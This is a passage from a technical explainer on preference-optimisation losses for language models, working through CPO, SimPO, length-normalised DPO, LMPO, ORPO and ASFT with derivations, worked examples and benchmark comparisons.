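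The same quality models selected the training pairs and scored the results, which could favour every method trained on those pairs. Xu and colleagues checked for this by asking bilingual speakers to rate English translations of 400 Chinese sentences. CPO's translations averaged 5.16 out of 6 and ALMA's 4.86. This supports the claim that CPO improved the translations, but the raters did not see any translations from DPO.

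### Is having no reference the same as a uniform reference?

Xu and colleagues describe CPO's preference term as DPO with a uniform reference model, whose probabilities for the two responses cancel. Later papers, including *InPars+* (2025), which applies CPO to information retrieval, repeat the description. Whether the description is correct depends on what the reference model is uniform over.

If the reference model is uniform over whole responses, its probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses are equal and cancel. But no such distribution exists when responses can have any length, because there are infinitely many of them and equal probabilities would sum to either zero or infinity, not one. Setting a maximum length solves this, but then nearly all the probability goes to responses of that length. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000 times as many responses of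 21 tokens as of 20.

The more natural choice is a model that is uniform over the V tokens of the vocabulary at every step, like the one in the discussion of AlphaDPO. Its reference gap depends on the lengths of the two responses, and the scaled score gap in DPO becomes

βΔθ + β × log V × (n_w − n_l)

where n_w and n_l are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The second term vanishes only if the lengths are equal, as in the second worked pair. In the first pair the chosen response is 20 tokens shorter, so with V = 128,000 and β = 0.1 the second term is −23.5, while βΔθ is only 1.6 before training. The loss would start at 21.9 instead of 0.18. If the longer response were the chosen one, the loss would be practically zero even though the shorter response is far more likely.

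Translations of one sentence usually have similar lengths, so the error is smaller in Xu and colleagues' setting, but one extra token still changes the scaled gap by about 1.2 in this example. DPO with Δref set to zero on every pair is a more accurate description of CPO's preference term.

### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

The reference-free loss can also come from a reinforcement learning objective of its own, as Liu, Liu and Cohan show in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. The objective replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are:

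E[r(x, y)] + β × H(π), where H(π) = E[−log π(y|x)]

The derivation follows DPO's with πref removed. The optimal policy is π*(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. The remaining steps are the same and give −log σ(βΔθ), which is CPO's loss without the SFT term. Liu, Liu and Cohan also prove that rewards of the form β log π can represent every class of equivalent rewards, as Rafailov and colleagues proved for log-ratios.

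In the earlier example with three responses, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the optimal probabilities are now 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, compared with 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 for DPO. The reference model's preference for the first response no longer affects the result. As β grows, DPO's optimum approaches the reference model, while the optimum without a reference model approaches equal probabilities for all three responses.

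The two objectives are closely related, because the KL penalty splits into two parts:

−β × KL(π ‖ πref) = β × H(π) + β × E[log πref(y|x)]

Dropping the reference removes the second part, which rewards the policy for writing text to which the SFT model assigns high probability. The remaining part rewards unpredictability, or entropy, which can increase with response length. A policy that writes 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.2 has an entropy of 24, and one that writes 40 tokens with the same average has an entropy of 48.

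The problem with unlimited length also affects this proof. If rewards are bounded below, every response adds at least a fixed positive amount to Z(x), so the sum over infinitely many responses is infinite and the objective has no optimum. DPO avoids this because the reference probabilities in its Z(x) sum to one. With a maximum length, Z(x) is finite, but each extra token multiplies the number of possible responses by V. At β = 0.1 and V = 128,000, the reward has to fall by about 1.2 per extra token to stop the longest responses from dominating the sum. Real reward functions are unlikely to fall that fast for gibberish of every length.

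The equivalence therefore holds for a finite set of responses, but a developer wouldn't want a language model to reach its optimum. Training doesn't reach it, because training uses a limited number of pairs and starts from the SFT model.

### Tests against DPO

Liu, Liu and Cohan tested the summed log-likelihood by itself, with no SFT term. They trained the Mistral 7B SFT model on UltraFeedback and compared three scores under the same logistic loss. The third score was log p(x|y), the log-probability of the prompt given the response.

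By Bayes' rule, p(x|y) = p(y|x) × p(x) / p(y). Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so p(x) cancels and the gap is

[log p(y_w|x) − log p(y_w)] − [log p(y_l|x) − log p(y_l)]

For a prompt x and response y, the score log p(y | x) − log p(y) has the form of DPO's gap, with p(y) as the reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan estimated p(y) by giving the frozen SFT model the response without its prompt. The score measures how much the prompt raises the probability of the response, so a stock phrase that would suit any prompt adds little to it. Suppose a chosen response has a log-likelihood of −24 with the prompt and −40 without it, while a rejected one has −40 and −50. Their scores are 16 and 10. Bayes' rule would strictly require p(y) to change along with the policy, so with a frozen model the method is DPO with a reference model that isn't given the prompt.

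These are the results at the best β for each score:

| Score | Best β | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Ranking accuracy | Average output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no preference training | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
| Reference log-ratio (DPO) | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| log p(y\|x) | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 |
| log p(x\|y) | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |

DPO beats the plain log-likelihood by 3.4 points, but 2.2 of those come from tuning β, since DPO scored 14.03 at the usual value of 0.1. The difference between the two alternatives is too small to mean much. Training with any of the three preference scores improved on the SFT model.

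Output length differs more clearly. Outputs were about twice as long with the plain log-likelihood as with DPO, whereas the prompt-blind reference kept them close to DPO's length. A reference model therefore seems to limit length even when it can't see the prompt, probably because its own log-likelihoods also fall as responses get longer. Liu, Liu and Cohan traced the long outputs to the end-of-sequence token. Compared with DPO, training on the plain log-likelihood pushed that token's probability to greater extremes but distinguished less between chosen and rejected responses.

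They suggest that the plain log-likelihood needs such a large β because higher entropy helps prevent the model from degenerating. The shape of the loss gives a more concrete explanation. At β = 100, a pair with a gap of −3 gets nearly full weight, and one with a gap of +1 gets almost none. A pair therefore stops influencing training almost as soon as the chosen response becomes more likely than the rejected one, much as in a hinge loss with no margin. This explains why ranking accuracy was highest for this score, and it limits how far the probabilities have to move.

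SLiC-HF and CPO have SFT terms that might correct these faults. Meng and colleagues tuned both methods, along with DPO, and obtained these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SLiC-HF | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 10.9 | 9.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
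| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 26.9 | 28.9 |

DPO was ahead in every setting, by up to 13 points. CPO beat DPO on Arena-Hard with Mistral Instruct, by 22.6 per cent to 16.3. However, Meng and colleagues found that CPO's responses were on average about 50 per cent longer than SimPO's, and Arena-Hard does not correct for length. Meng and colleagues also tried summed log-likelihood with a target margin and no SFT term. It scored 11.9 on the Mistral base model and 19.1 on the instruct model, again below DPO, and produced long, repetitive text.

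CPO's success in translation is consistent with these results, because a source sentence largely determines how long its translation should be. That leaves less room for the length drift seen in open-ended chat. Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens deals with length directly, and earlier methods such as RRHF had already done this.

### What the reference model costs

Xu and colleagues calculate that DPO needs twice as much memory as CPO and twice as much computation in the forward pass. The saving over a whole training run is much smaller. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO, which also has no reference model, took about 20 per cent less time and used about 10 per cent less memory per GPU than a standard implementation of DPO on eight H100 GPUs.

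The reference model needs only a forward pass, whereas the policy also needs a backward pass to compute gradients, which typically takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Removing the reference therefore saves about a quarter of the computation. It saves a smaller share of the memory because the policy also has to store gradients and the optimiser's running averages. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the reference need not have come close to doubling memory use. They trained only 12 million added parameters on top of a frozen 13-billion-parameter model, and the policy and the reference could have shared that frozen model.

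Meng and colleagues note that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if developers ran the reference passes separately from training, though this was not standard practice. Because the reference is frozen, one pass over the data is enough. For the 61,100 training pairs in UltraFeedback, that pass produces 122,200 numbers, which take up about half a megabyte. Over three epochs, the reference passes would then make up about a tenth of the total computation instead of a quarter. A developer who tries several values of β can reuse the same numbers.

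TRL can compute the reference model's log-probabilities before training through a setting called precompute_ref_log_probs. Hugging Face's documentation from August 2026 says that this saves memory because the reference model does not have to stay loaded during training, and that the precomputation can use larger batches. The setting is off by default. It does not work with streamed datasets or with Liger Kernel, an add-on that speeds up training and reduces memory use. It also does not work if the reference is updated during training, as in TR-DPO, because the stored values would become out of date. EasyDeL, another training library, has the same setting, also off by default.

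## Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens

The summed log-likelihood tends to be higher for short responses than for long ones, whatever their quality. This length bias explains why the chosen response starts 16 ahead in the first worked pair. If the rejected response had stopped after 20 tokens with the same average per token, its log-likelihood would be −20 and the chosen response would start 4 behind.

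A loss on the summed score gives little weight to pairs in which the shorter response won, because the chosen response already scores well above the rejected one. When the longer response won, its score starts far below the other's, and the pair keeps nearly its full weight until the longer response's probability has risen enough to offset its extra tokens. Meng and colleagues argue that this inflates the probabilities of long sequences and risks degenerate text. They trained models on UltraFeedback with summed and with averaged log-likelihoods. After training on the sum, chosen responses that were shorter than their rejected partners still had the lower average log-likelihood. After training on the average, chosen responses scored higher than rejected ones whatever the difference in length.

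The remedy is to use the average log-likelihood, s = log πθ(y|x) / |y|, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. RRHF, an earlier ranking method, already used this score, in the loss

max(0, s_l − s_w) − λ log πθ(y_w|x)

On the first worked pair, the hinge is 0.20 before training and 0.10 after, and it would reach zero once the two averages were equal. The SFT term, as written, sums over tokens, so at λ = 0.1, the smallest value Meng and colleagues tried, it pushes up each token of a 305-token chosen response about 30 times as hard as the hinge does. RRHF is therefore a poor test of the averaged score.

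### SimPO's objective

SimPO puts the averaged score into the logistic loss, with a fixed target margin and no SFT term:

loss = −log σ(β(s_w − s_l) − γ)

Training moves the gap for the first worked pair from −0.20 to −0.10. With β = 2 and γ = 1, this lowers the loss from −log σ(−1.4) = 1.62 to −log σ(−1.2) = 1.46. The pair's gradient weight barely changes, from 0.80 to 0.77, whereas under DPO it fell from 0.50 to 0.38. The gap must rise by another 0.60, to γ/β = 0.5 per token, before the loss falls to 0.69. At that point a typical token of the chosen response is 1.65 times as likely as a typical token of the rejected one.

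SimPO uses a much larger β than DPO, in large part because it averages the log-likelihood over tokens instead of summing it. For a response of 305 tokens, β = 2 multiplies each token's log-probability by 2/305, or 0.0066, which is close to the β of 0.01 at which DPO did best on Mistral 7B. Meng and colleagues used values of β from 2.0 to 2.5 and of γ from 0.3 to 1.6. According to *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), SimPO's performance collapsed with β = 0.1, a usual value for DPO, and three epochs of training. The margin is a likely cause, because at that β even γ = 0.3 sets a target gap of 3 in average log-probability per token. To reach it, a typical chosen token would have to be 20 times as likely as a typical rejected one.

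Averaging also changes how strongly the gradient pushes each token's probability up or down. With DPO or the summed log-likelihood, every token in a pair has a coefficient of the same size in the gradient, so a longer response has more influence in total. SimPO divides each response's gradient by the response's length. In the first pair, the upward push on each chosen token is therefore twice as strong as the downward push on each rejected token.

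### What the averaged score implies about probabilities

Meng and colleagues did not derive SimPO from a reward-maximisation problem, but one can work backwards from its loss to see which policy would minimise it. Suppose that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with reward r, and set γ to zero. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when β(s_w − s_l) equals the difference in reward for every pair. Then βs must equal r plus some constant c for the prompt, and therefore

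πθ(y|x) = exp(|y| × (r(x, y) + c) / β)

The probabilities have to sum to one, which fixes c. DPO's constant for each prompt doesn't affect which response is more likely, but here the response's length multiplies c. With β = 2, raising c by 0.1 would multiply the probability of a 20-token response by 2.7 and that of a 40-token response by 7.4. A higher c therefore favours longer responses, although c has nothing to do with how good any response is.

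The example again has three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. If each is a single token, their probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, the same as with the summed score. If the middle response has five tokens instead, the probabilities become 0.119, 0.004 and 0.878. The averaged scores are −2.13, −1.13 and −0.13, exactly one apart, so the loss is at its minimum, yet the policy produces the worst response about 34 times as often as the middle one.

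Averaging does fix one fault of the summed score, which has no optimum when responses can be any length. With averaging, c can always fall far enough for the probabilities to sum to one. The resulting distribution can still be strange. If every possible string of tokens had the same reward, the total probability of all n-token strings would be qⁿ for some fixed q, and these totals sum to one only if q is 1/2. Half of all responses would then be one token long, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Real training starts from an SFT model and stops long before such an optimum, so the formula is best read as a description of what the loss does not determine.

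With a positive margin γ, the best scaled gap no longer equals the difference in reward. If 80 per cent of raters prefer one response, the best scaled gap is 1.39 without a margin and 2.15 with γ = 1. An even split still gives a gap of zero. The margin therefore widens the gap when raters clearly prefer one response.

### The argument from generation

Meng and colleagues justify the average as the score that matches generation, citing its use in beam search and multiple-choice tests. In their own chat experiments, they sampled the AlpacaEval 2 responses at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9 and decoded the Arena-Hard responses greedily, taking the most likely next token at each step, rather than using beam search. Neither method compares complete responses or divides by length. Matching generation is a reason to use a score that depends only on the policy, but it gives little reason to prefer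 the average to the sum.

SimPO's loss also has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues instead rely on small learning rates (between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶), a varied dataset and the robustness of pretrained models. They found the KL divergence from the SFT model stayed reasonably small on held-out chosen responses. They acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its responses degenerate.

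### What the ablations show

The experimental case for averaging is stronger. Meng and colleagues removed each part of SimPO in turn and reported these win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in 2024:

| | Mistral 7B base, length-controlled | Mistral 7B base, raw | Mistral 7B instruct, length-controlled | Mistral 7B instruct, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 34.8 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 30.9 | 34.2 |
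| SimPO without averaging | 11.9 | 13.2 | 19.1 | 19.7 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 26.8 | 24.9 |

Averaging matters more than the margin in both settings. The margin seems to matter much less for the instruct model, but removing it was also a smaller change there, because its tuned value was only 0.3, against 1.6 for the base model. Without a margin, SimPO still leads DPO by 4.1 points on the instruct model and by 1.7 on the base model, where each raw win rate has a standard deviation of about one point.

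Wu and colleagues obtained a less dramatic result. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO without averaging beat DPO in three of four settings on both the raw and the length-controlled win rate, and in one of them it led by at least ten points. Dropping the average evidently does not always push SimPO below DPO, and the size of the loss may depend heavily on tuning.

Meng and colleagues also measured the Spearman rank correlation between average log-likelihood and response length on held-out data. It was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which is similar to the SFT model's correlation. Training on the sum makes long responses more probable per token, as the overcompensation argument predicts. DPO's correlation is in between because subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood cancels part of the effect.

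These correlations do not predict how long a model's responses are. On Mistral base, DPO had the higher correlation, but its responses to AlpacaEval 2 averaged 1,477 characters, compared with 1,868 for SimPO. A fairer comparison is between SimPO with and without averaging, where averaging shortened the responses by up to 25 per cent in most cases while raising the win rate.

### The length effect that averaging leaves behind

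The average log-likelihood still correlates with response length, at 0.34. Longer responses tend to have a higher average, probably because later tokens have more context and are easier to predict. This bias is the opposite of the sum's, which favours shorter responses.

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *REFA* that averaging creates a loophole. They conjecture that, for some coherent responses, the average uncertainty per token falls as length increases, and they find this trend on UltraFeedback with the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. A model trained to lower the average score of bad responses could then do so by shortening them, without learning why they are bad.

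The trend makes the shortcut possible, but it is not evidence that models use it. Training cannot shorten the rejected responses in a fixed dataset, so the shortcut could matter only through what the model later writes, for example when its own responses become training data in the next round. SimPO's published outputs do not look truncated, since they were longer than DPO's in three of Meng and colleagues' four settings.

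REFA's remedy is a penalty on the end-of-sequence token:

λ × P(end at |y|) × max(0, target length − |y|)

Gupta and colleagues set the target to the length of the longest response to the same prompt, which is 40 tokens in the first worked pair. The rejected response meets the target and incurs no penalty. The chosen one falls 20 tokens short, so the penalty discourages the model from ending the better response where it does. With a single chosen and a single rejected response, the rest of the REFA loss reduces to SimPO's. REFA's headline result, a length-controlled win rate of 52.2 per cent with Llama 3 8B Instruct, comes from iterative training on whole sets of responses, so it can't be credited to the penalty alone.

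Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, raise a different objection: nothing in SimPO's loss stops the likelihoods of both responses from falling. Their method, LMPO, keeps the averaged score and replaces the fixed margin with one that depends on the pair:

m = (1 − p_w) × (1 − (p_w − p_l)⁵)

Here p is the exponential of the average log-likelihood after a further adjustment for length. LMPO then standardises m during training and multiplies it by a coefficient λ. For the first worked pair, p_w is 0.17 and p_l is 0.47 before training. The second factor is 1.003, so it has almost no effect, and even a difference of 0.5 between the two probabilities would change it by only 3 per cent. In practice the margin is close to 1 − p_w, so it shrinks as the chosen response becomes more likely, much as an SFT term does.

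The benchmark results are close to SimPO's. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model | SimPO, as run for the comparison | LMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 17.7 | 20.9 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 43.9 | 43.7 |

LMPO leads clearly only on the Mistral base model, where Meng and colleagues had reported 21.5 for SimPO. The two SimPO runs differ by more than LMPO's lead. LMPO's responses on that model were about a quarter shorter, at 1,351 characters against 1,803, which is an advantage if the quality is equal.

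The same experiments undermine the explanation for LMPO's success. LMPO was meant to stop the log-likelihoods of chosen responses from falling. On Mistral base, raising λ from 0.05 to 1.0, the best setting, made them fall faster, yet it lifted the length-controlled win rate from 16.1 to 20.9. Li and colleagues also acknowledge weak results in mathematics.

### Averaging with a reference model

SimPO makes two changes to DPO's score at once, since it divides by length and drops the reference model. Length-normalised DPO makes only the first:

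s(x, y) = (1/|y|) × log(πθ(y|x) / πref(y|x))

For the first worked pair after training, averaging turns the log-ratios of −1 and −6 into −0.05 and −0.15 per token, a gap of 0.10. With β = 5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, as it does for ordinary DPO with β = 0.1. The two scores would differ if training instead lowered every token's log-probability by 0.05. The log-ratios in ordinary DPO would then be −1 and −2, a gap of 1 in favour of the shorter response, but the averaged gap would be zero.

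Dividing by length means that DPO no longer corresponds to the KL-regularised objective. The policy that fits Bradley-Terry preferences exactly becomes πref(y|x) × exp(|y|(r + c)/β). Responses with a reward above −c gain probability, those below lose it, and the change grows with length. With β = 5 and r + c = 0.1, a 20-token response becomes 1.5 times as likely as under the reference model, and a 40-token response 2.2 times.

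*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* uses the name "length-normed DPO" for a different method. That method keeps the summed log-ratios and adds a term for the difference in length, so its results are not evidence about averaging.

The best-known use of true length-normalised DPO is in Tülu 3, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2. Before choosing it, the developers compared several methods on an early SFT checkpoint with UltraFeedback as the training data. *Tulu 3* (2024) gives each run's average over the project's benchmarks. The runs below all used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷:

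| Method | β | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Length-normalised DPO was the only method to beat the starting checkpoint, and it did so again in a sixth run with a lower learning rate (56.1). But the developers tried six settings of it, two of SimPO and only one of DPO. Over three epochs at the same learning rate, its best run beat DPO by only half a point. Training for one epoch instead of three added 3.9 points at β = 5, but the developers didn't try this with ordinary DPO. The table is better evidence for keeping the reference model than for length normalisation,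 because SimPO, trained for one epoch at the same learning rate, scored 4.4 points lower than length-normalised DPO. However, SimPO also differed in having a target margin and batches four times as large.

The final Tülu 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, were trained for one epoch with β = 5. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also applied the loss to SFT checkpoints of several open models, including two from Ai2's later OLMo 2 family, with β = 5 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for the 1-billion-parameter one. The study used this loss because the Tülu 3 developers recommended it, and was not designed to test it.

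A more recent method gives a closer view of what averaging contributes when the reference stays. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use data in which annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred a response, on a scale k from 1 to 3. Their loss is

−log σ((β × gap − k) / q(x))

where the gap is the difference in average log-ratio and q(x) is a scale for the prompt, between 0.5 and 2. A strong preference demands a wider gap, and a large q softens the loss around that target. To learn q, they train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and score the remaining fifth with each. A small network then learns to predict a suitable scale from the prompt. They set β by multiplying DPO's 0.05 by the median response length of 364.5 tokens, which gives 18.2. On the first worked pair, the scaled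 gap after training would be 1.82. With q = 1, the loss would be 0.36 for a weak preference and 1.45 for a strong one.

Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and had a reward model compare each policy's responses with those of ordinary DPO. Their tables contain versions with and without averaging:

| Method | Averaged | Learned scale | Win rate against DPO, 400 prompts | Win rate against DPO, 800 other prompts |
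|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with margin k | No | No | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| The same, averaged | Yes | No | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| DPO with margin k and scale | No | Yes | 59.4 | 55.8 |
| The full method | Yes | Yes | 68.0 | 65.3 |
| SimPO (no reference model) | Yes | No | 61.0 | 58.9 |

The first two rows differ only in the averaging and the matching change in β. Averaging adds 3.9 points on one set of prompts and 1.8 on the other, where each win rate has a margin of error of more than 3 points. With the learned scale, averaging adds 8.6 and 9.5 points, but this comparison is less direct because the unaveraged version's scale came from smaller auxiliary policies with 1 billion parameters.

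The evidence about the reference model is mixed. SimPO beat the averaged version without a learned scale on the larger set of prompts and lost to it on the smaller one. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the length-controlled win rates were 21.6 per cent for the full method, 17.8 without the learned scale, 16.4 for DPO and 15.3 for SimPO. All these policies come from a single random seed, and Khorasani and colleagues did not exhaustively retune the baselines. The full method also needs the five auxiliary training runs, which take much more compute than keeping a reference model.

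## Log-odds

An average log-likelihood can't rise above zero, because it is the log of a number no greater than one. ORPO starts from the same average as SimPO but converts it into odds, which have no upper limit. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 gives odds of 3. Dividing one set of odds by another gives an odds ratio.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO; Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) uses the log-odds score from the worked pairs, s = log p − log(1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, not the probability of the whole response. Under the reference model, the chosen response in the first worked pair has a p of 0.30 and odds of 0.43. Hong and colleagues say that odds of k mean the model is k times more likely to generate the response than not to. Odds of 0.43 would then mean that the model writes this exact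 response three times in ten, but it does so about once in 26 billion attempts.

Averaging also makes the odds matter, because without it the log-odds would be almost identical to the summed log-likelihood. With the response's true probability, e^(−24), the log-odds would be −24 − log(1 − e^(−24)), which equals −24 to about ten decimal places. Real responses are longer, so the agreement would be even closer.

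| p | Average log-likelihood | Log-odds | 1/(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −3.91 | −3.89 | 1.02 |
| 0.30 | −1.20 | −0.85 | 1.43 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | 2.20 | 10 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 | 100 |

The last column is the slope of the log-odds with respect to the average log-likelihood. The two scores are almost the same for small p, and the difference between them grows as p approaches one.

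The difference in range affects how far training can widen a gap. The rejected response in the first pair starts with an average log-probability of −1.00, so under SimPO's score, even a certain chosen response would give a gap of only 1.00 unless the rejected response became less likely. Under log-odds, raising the chosen response's p from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.40 to the gap, which can keep growing without limit as p approaches 1. This rarely matters in practice for open-ended chat, because a good model spreads its probability over many wordings, and a p near 0.99 would mean that it had nearly memorised one of them.

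The odds ratio is easy to confuse with the likelihood ratio. Hong and colleagues describe the odds ratio as how much more likely the model is to generate the chosen response than the rejected one, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. Before training, the first pair has an odds ratio of 0.74, while the ratio of the two values of p is 0.82. The ratio of the actual probabilities of the two responses is e¹⁶, or about 9 million.

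### ORPO's loss and gradient

Hong and colleagues wanted to learn preferences during SFT itself, without a separate stage or a reference model. They had fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF. The log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose along with those of the chosen ones, and sometimes ended up higher. SFT teaches the model the general style of the data, which both responses share. ORPO adds a penalty on the rejected response:

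loss = −log p_w − λ log σ(s_w − s_l)

The first term is the SFT loss per token, and λ weights the second. Written in the template used for the other methods, the second term has β = 1 and no target margin.

In the first worked pair, the log-odds gap goes from −0.30 to −0.14, so the preference term falls from 0.85 to 0.77. The SFT term rises from 1.20 to 1.25 because the chosen response became less likely. With λ = 0.1, the total ORPO loss rises from 1.29 to 1.33, and with λ = 1 it falls from 2.05 to 2.02. The change lowers the loss only when λ is above about 0.57.

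To find the gradient, start with a single score. A small increase in log p raises the first part of the score by the same amount, and it also lowers 1 − p. The gradient of log(1 − p) is −p/(1 − p) times the gradient of log p, so

∇s = (1 + p/(1 − p)) × ∇log p = ∇log p / (1 − p)

The gradient of −log σ(gap) is −σ(−gap) times the gradient of the gap. Since the gap is the log of the odds ratio, OR, the weight σ(−gap) equals 1/(1 + OR). The gradient of ORPO's preference term, before λ multiplies it, is therefore

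−1/(1 + OR) × [∇log p_w / (1 − p_w) − ∇log p_l / (1 − p_l)]

Hong and colleagues derive the same expression without the leading minus sign, because they start from log σ, whereas the loss is −log σ. The weight works as it does in DPO, and on the first pair it falls from 0.57 to 0.54.

The new factor, 1/(1 − p), is 1.43 at p = 0.3 and 10 at p = 0.9, so it amplifies the gradient of responses that are already likely. The latest revision of *ORPO*, from March 2024, states the opposite, that the factor amplifies gradients when the likelihood is low. The next sentence, however, says that the model adapts faster to chosen responses as their likelihood increases, which fits the formula.

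As the chosen response's p rises, its factor grows but the pair's weight shrinks. If the rejected response stays at p = 0.3 while the chosen response's p rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the factor rises from 1.43 to 10 and the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.045. Their product, which is the upward push on the chosen response's average log-likelihood, falls from 0.71 to 0.45.

The factor has its full effect when the model confidently prefers the rejected response. If the chosen response has a p of 0.3 and the rejected one has a p of 0.9, the weight is 0.95 and the downward push on the rejected response is 9.5. For the same pair, the averaged log-likelihood with β = 1 gives a push of 0.75.

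### The case for odds over probability ratios

Replacing the odds ratio with the probability ratio p_w/p_l would turn the preference term into SimPO's loss without a margin. Hong and colleagues argue that the probability ratio suppresses rejected responses too strongly during SFT, when the model hasn't yet adapted to the data.

The theoretical support for using the log odds ratio rather than the log probability ratio is a simulation. It draws 50,000 pairs of numbers, X₁ and X₂, each uniformly between 0 and 1, to stand for the p of two responses. For each pair it computes the log odds ratio and the log probability ratio, the second multiplied by a β of either 0.2 or 1. The log odds ratios spread widely, while the log probability ratios cluster around zero. The loss gets small only when the quantity inside the sigmoid is large. The argument is that if ordinary differences in p produce only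 small log probability ratios, training has to create extreme differences, and it will do so by greatly lowering the probability of the rejected response's tokens.

The standard deviations, calculated from the formulas without sampling, are 2.57 for the log odds ratio, 1.41 for the log probability ratio with β = 1, and 0.28 with β = 0.2. Setting β to about 1.8 would give the log probability ratio the same standard deviation as the log odds ratio. The two distributions would still differ in shape, but the simulation mainly shows a difference in scale, which β is meant to set.

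We can also ask how far p must fall for the rejected response if it stays at 0.3 for the chosen response and training continues until the quantity inside the sigmoid is 2, where the loss is 0.13.

| Score | Rejected response's p at that point |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.055 |
| Average log-likelihood, β = 0.2 | 0.00001 |
| Average log-likelihood, β = 1 | 0.041 |
| Average log-likelihood, β = 1.2 | 0.057 |
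| Average log-likelihood, β = 2 | 0.11 |

The odds ratio is slightly milder than the probability ratio with β = 1 and far milder than the probability ratio with β = 0.2. But SimPO uses a β of 2 or more, which makes the probability ratio milder than the odds ratio, leaving aside SimPO's margin. A β of 0.2 is ordinary in DPO, but when applied to the average log-probability over a 305-token response, it is equivalent to a DPO β of about 0.0007.

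A single β can't reproduce the log-odds at every p, because the factor 1/(1 − p) acts like a β that rises with p. If the chosen response had a p of 0.9 in the same exercise, matching the odds ratio would take a β of about 4. Half of the simulation's draws are above 0.5, so high values of p have a lot of influence on its results. In the worked pairs, p is between about 0.26 and 0.37, and the factor is between 1.35 and 1.58. Over this narrow range, the log-odds gap is roughly a constant multiple of the averaged gap. For the first pair, it is 1.50 times the averaged gap before training and 1.43 times after.

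If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the preference term alone is lowest when s = r + c, where r is the reward and c is a constant for the prompt, so p = σ(r + c). In the earlier example with three single-token responses and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the optimal probabilities are 0.14, 0.31 and 0.55. They were 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 with log-likelihood as the score, so the log-odds produce a milder policy at β = 1. Using the log-likelihood with β raised to 1.5 gives nearly the same policy as the log-odds, with probabilities of 0.15, 0.29 and 0.56.

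Gorbatovski and colleagues note that nobody has derived the log-odds score from a reinforcement learning objective, as Rafailov and colleagues did for DPO's score, so its justification has to come from experiments. Hong and colleagues compared the probability ratio with the odds ratio by training on UltraFeedback with each. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of rejected responses quickly fell below −4, a p of less than 0.02. With the odds ratio, it fell that far only after the model had begun to overfit. The result agrees with their prediction, but both runs used the same hyperparameters, so it doesn't show whether the probability ratio would have done as well with its own β.

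### ASFT and its relation to ORPO

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, apply the same score to each response separately. ASFT stands for aligned supervised fine-tuning, and its loss is

loss = −log p_w + λ × [−log σ(s_w) − log σ(−s_l)]

The sigmoid undoes the log-odds, because σ(log(p/(1 − p))) is simply p, and σ(−s) is 1 − p. Gorbatovski and colleagues use this to simplify the part in square brackets, the alignment term, to

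−log p_w − log(1 − p_l)

This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification, with the chosen response labelled 1 and the rejected one labelled 0. The full loss becomes −(1 + λ) log p_w − λ log(1 − p_l), which no longer contains the odds. The first term is SFT with a larger coefficient, and the second is an "unlikelihood" penalty of a kind earlier researchers used to discourage repetition.

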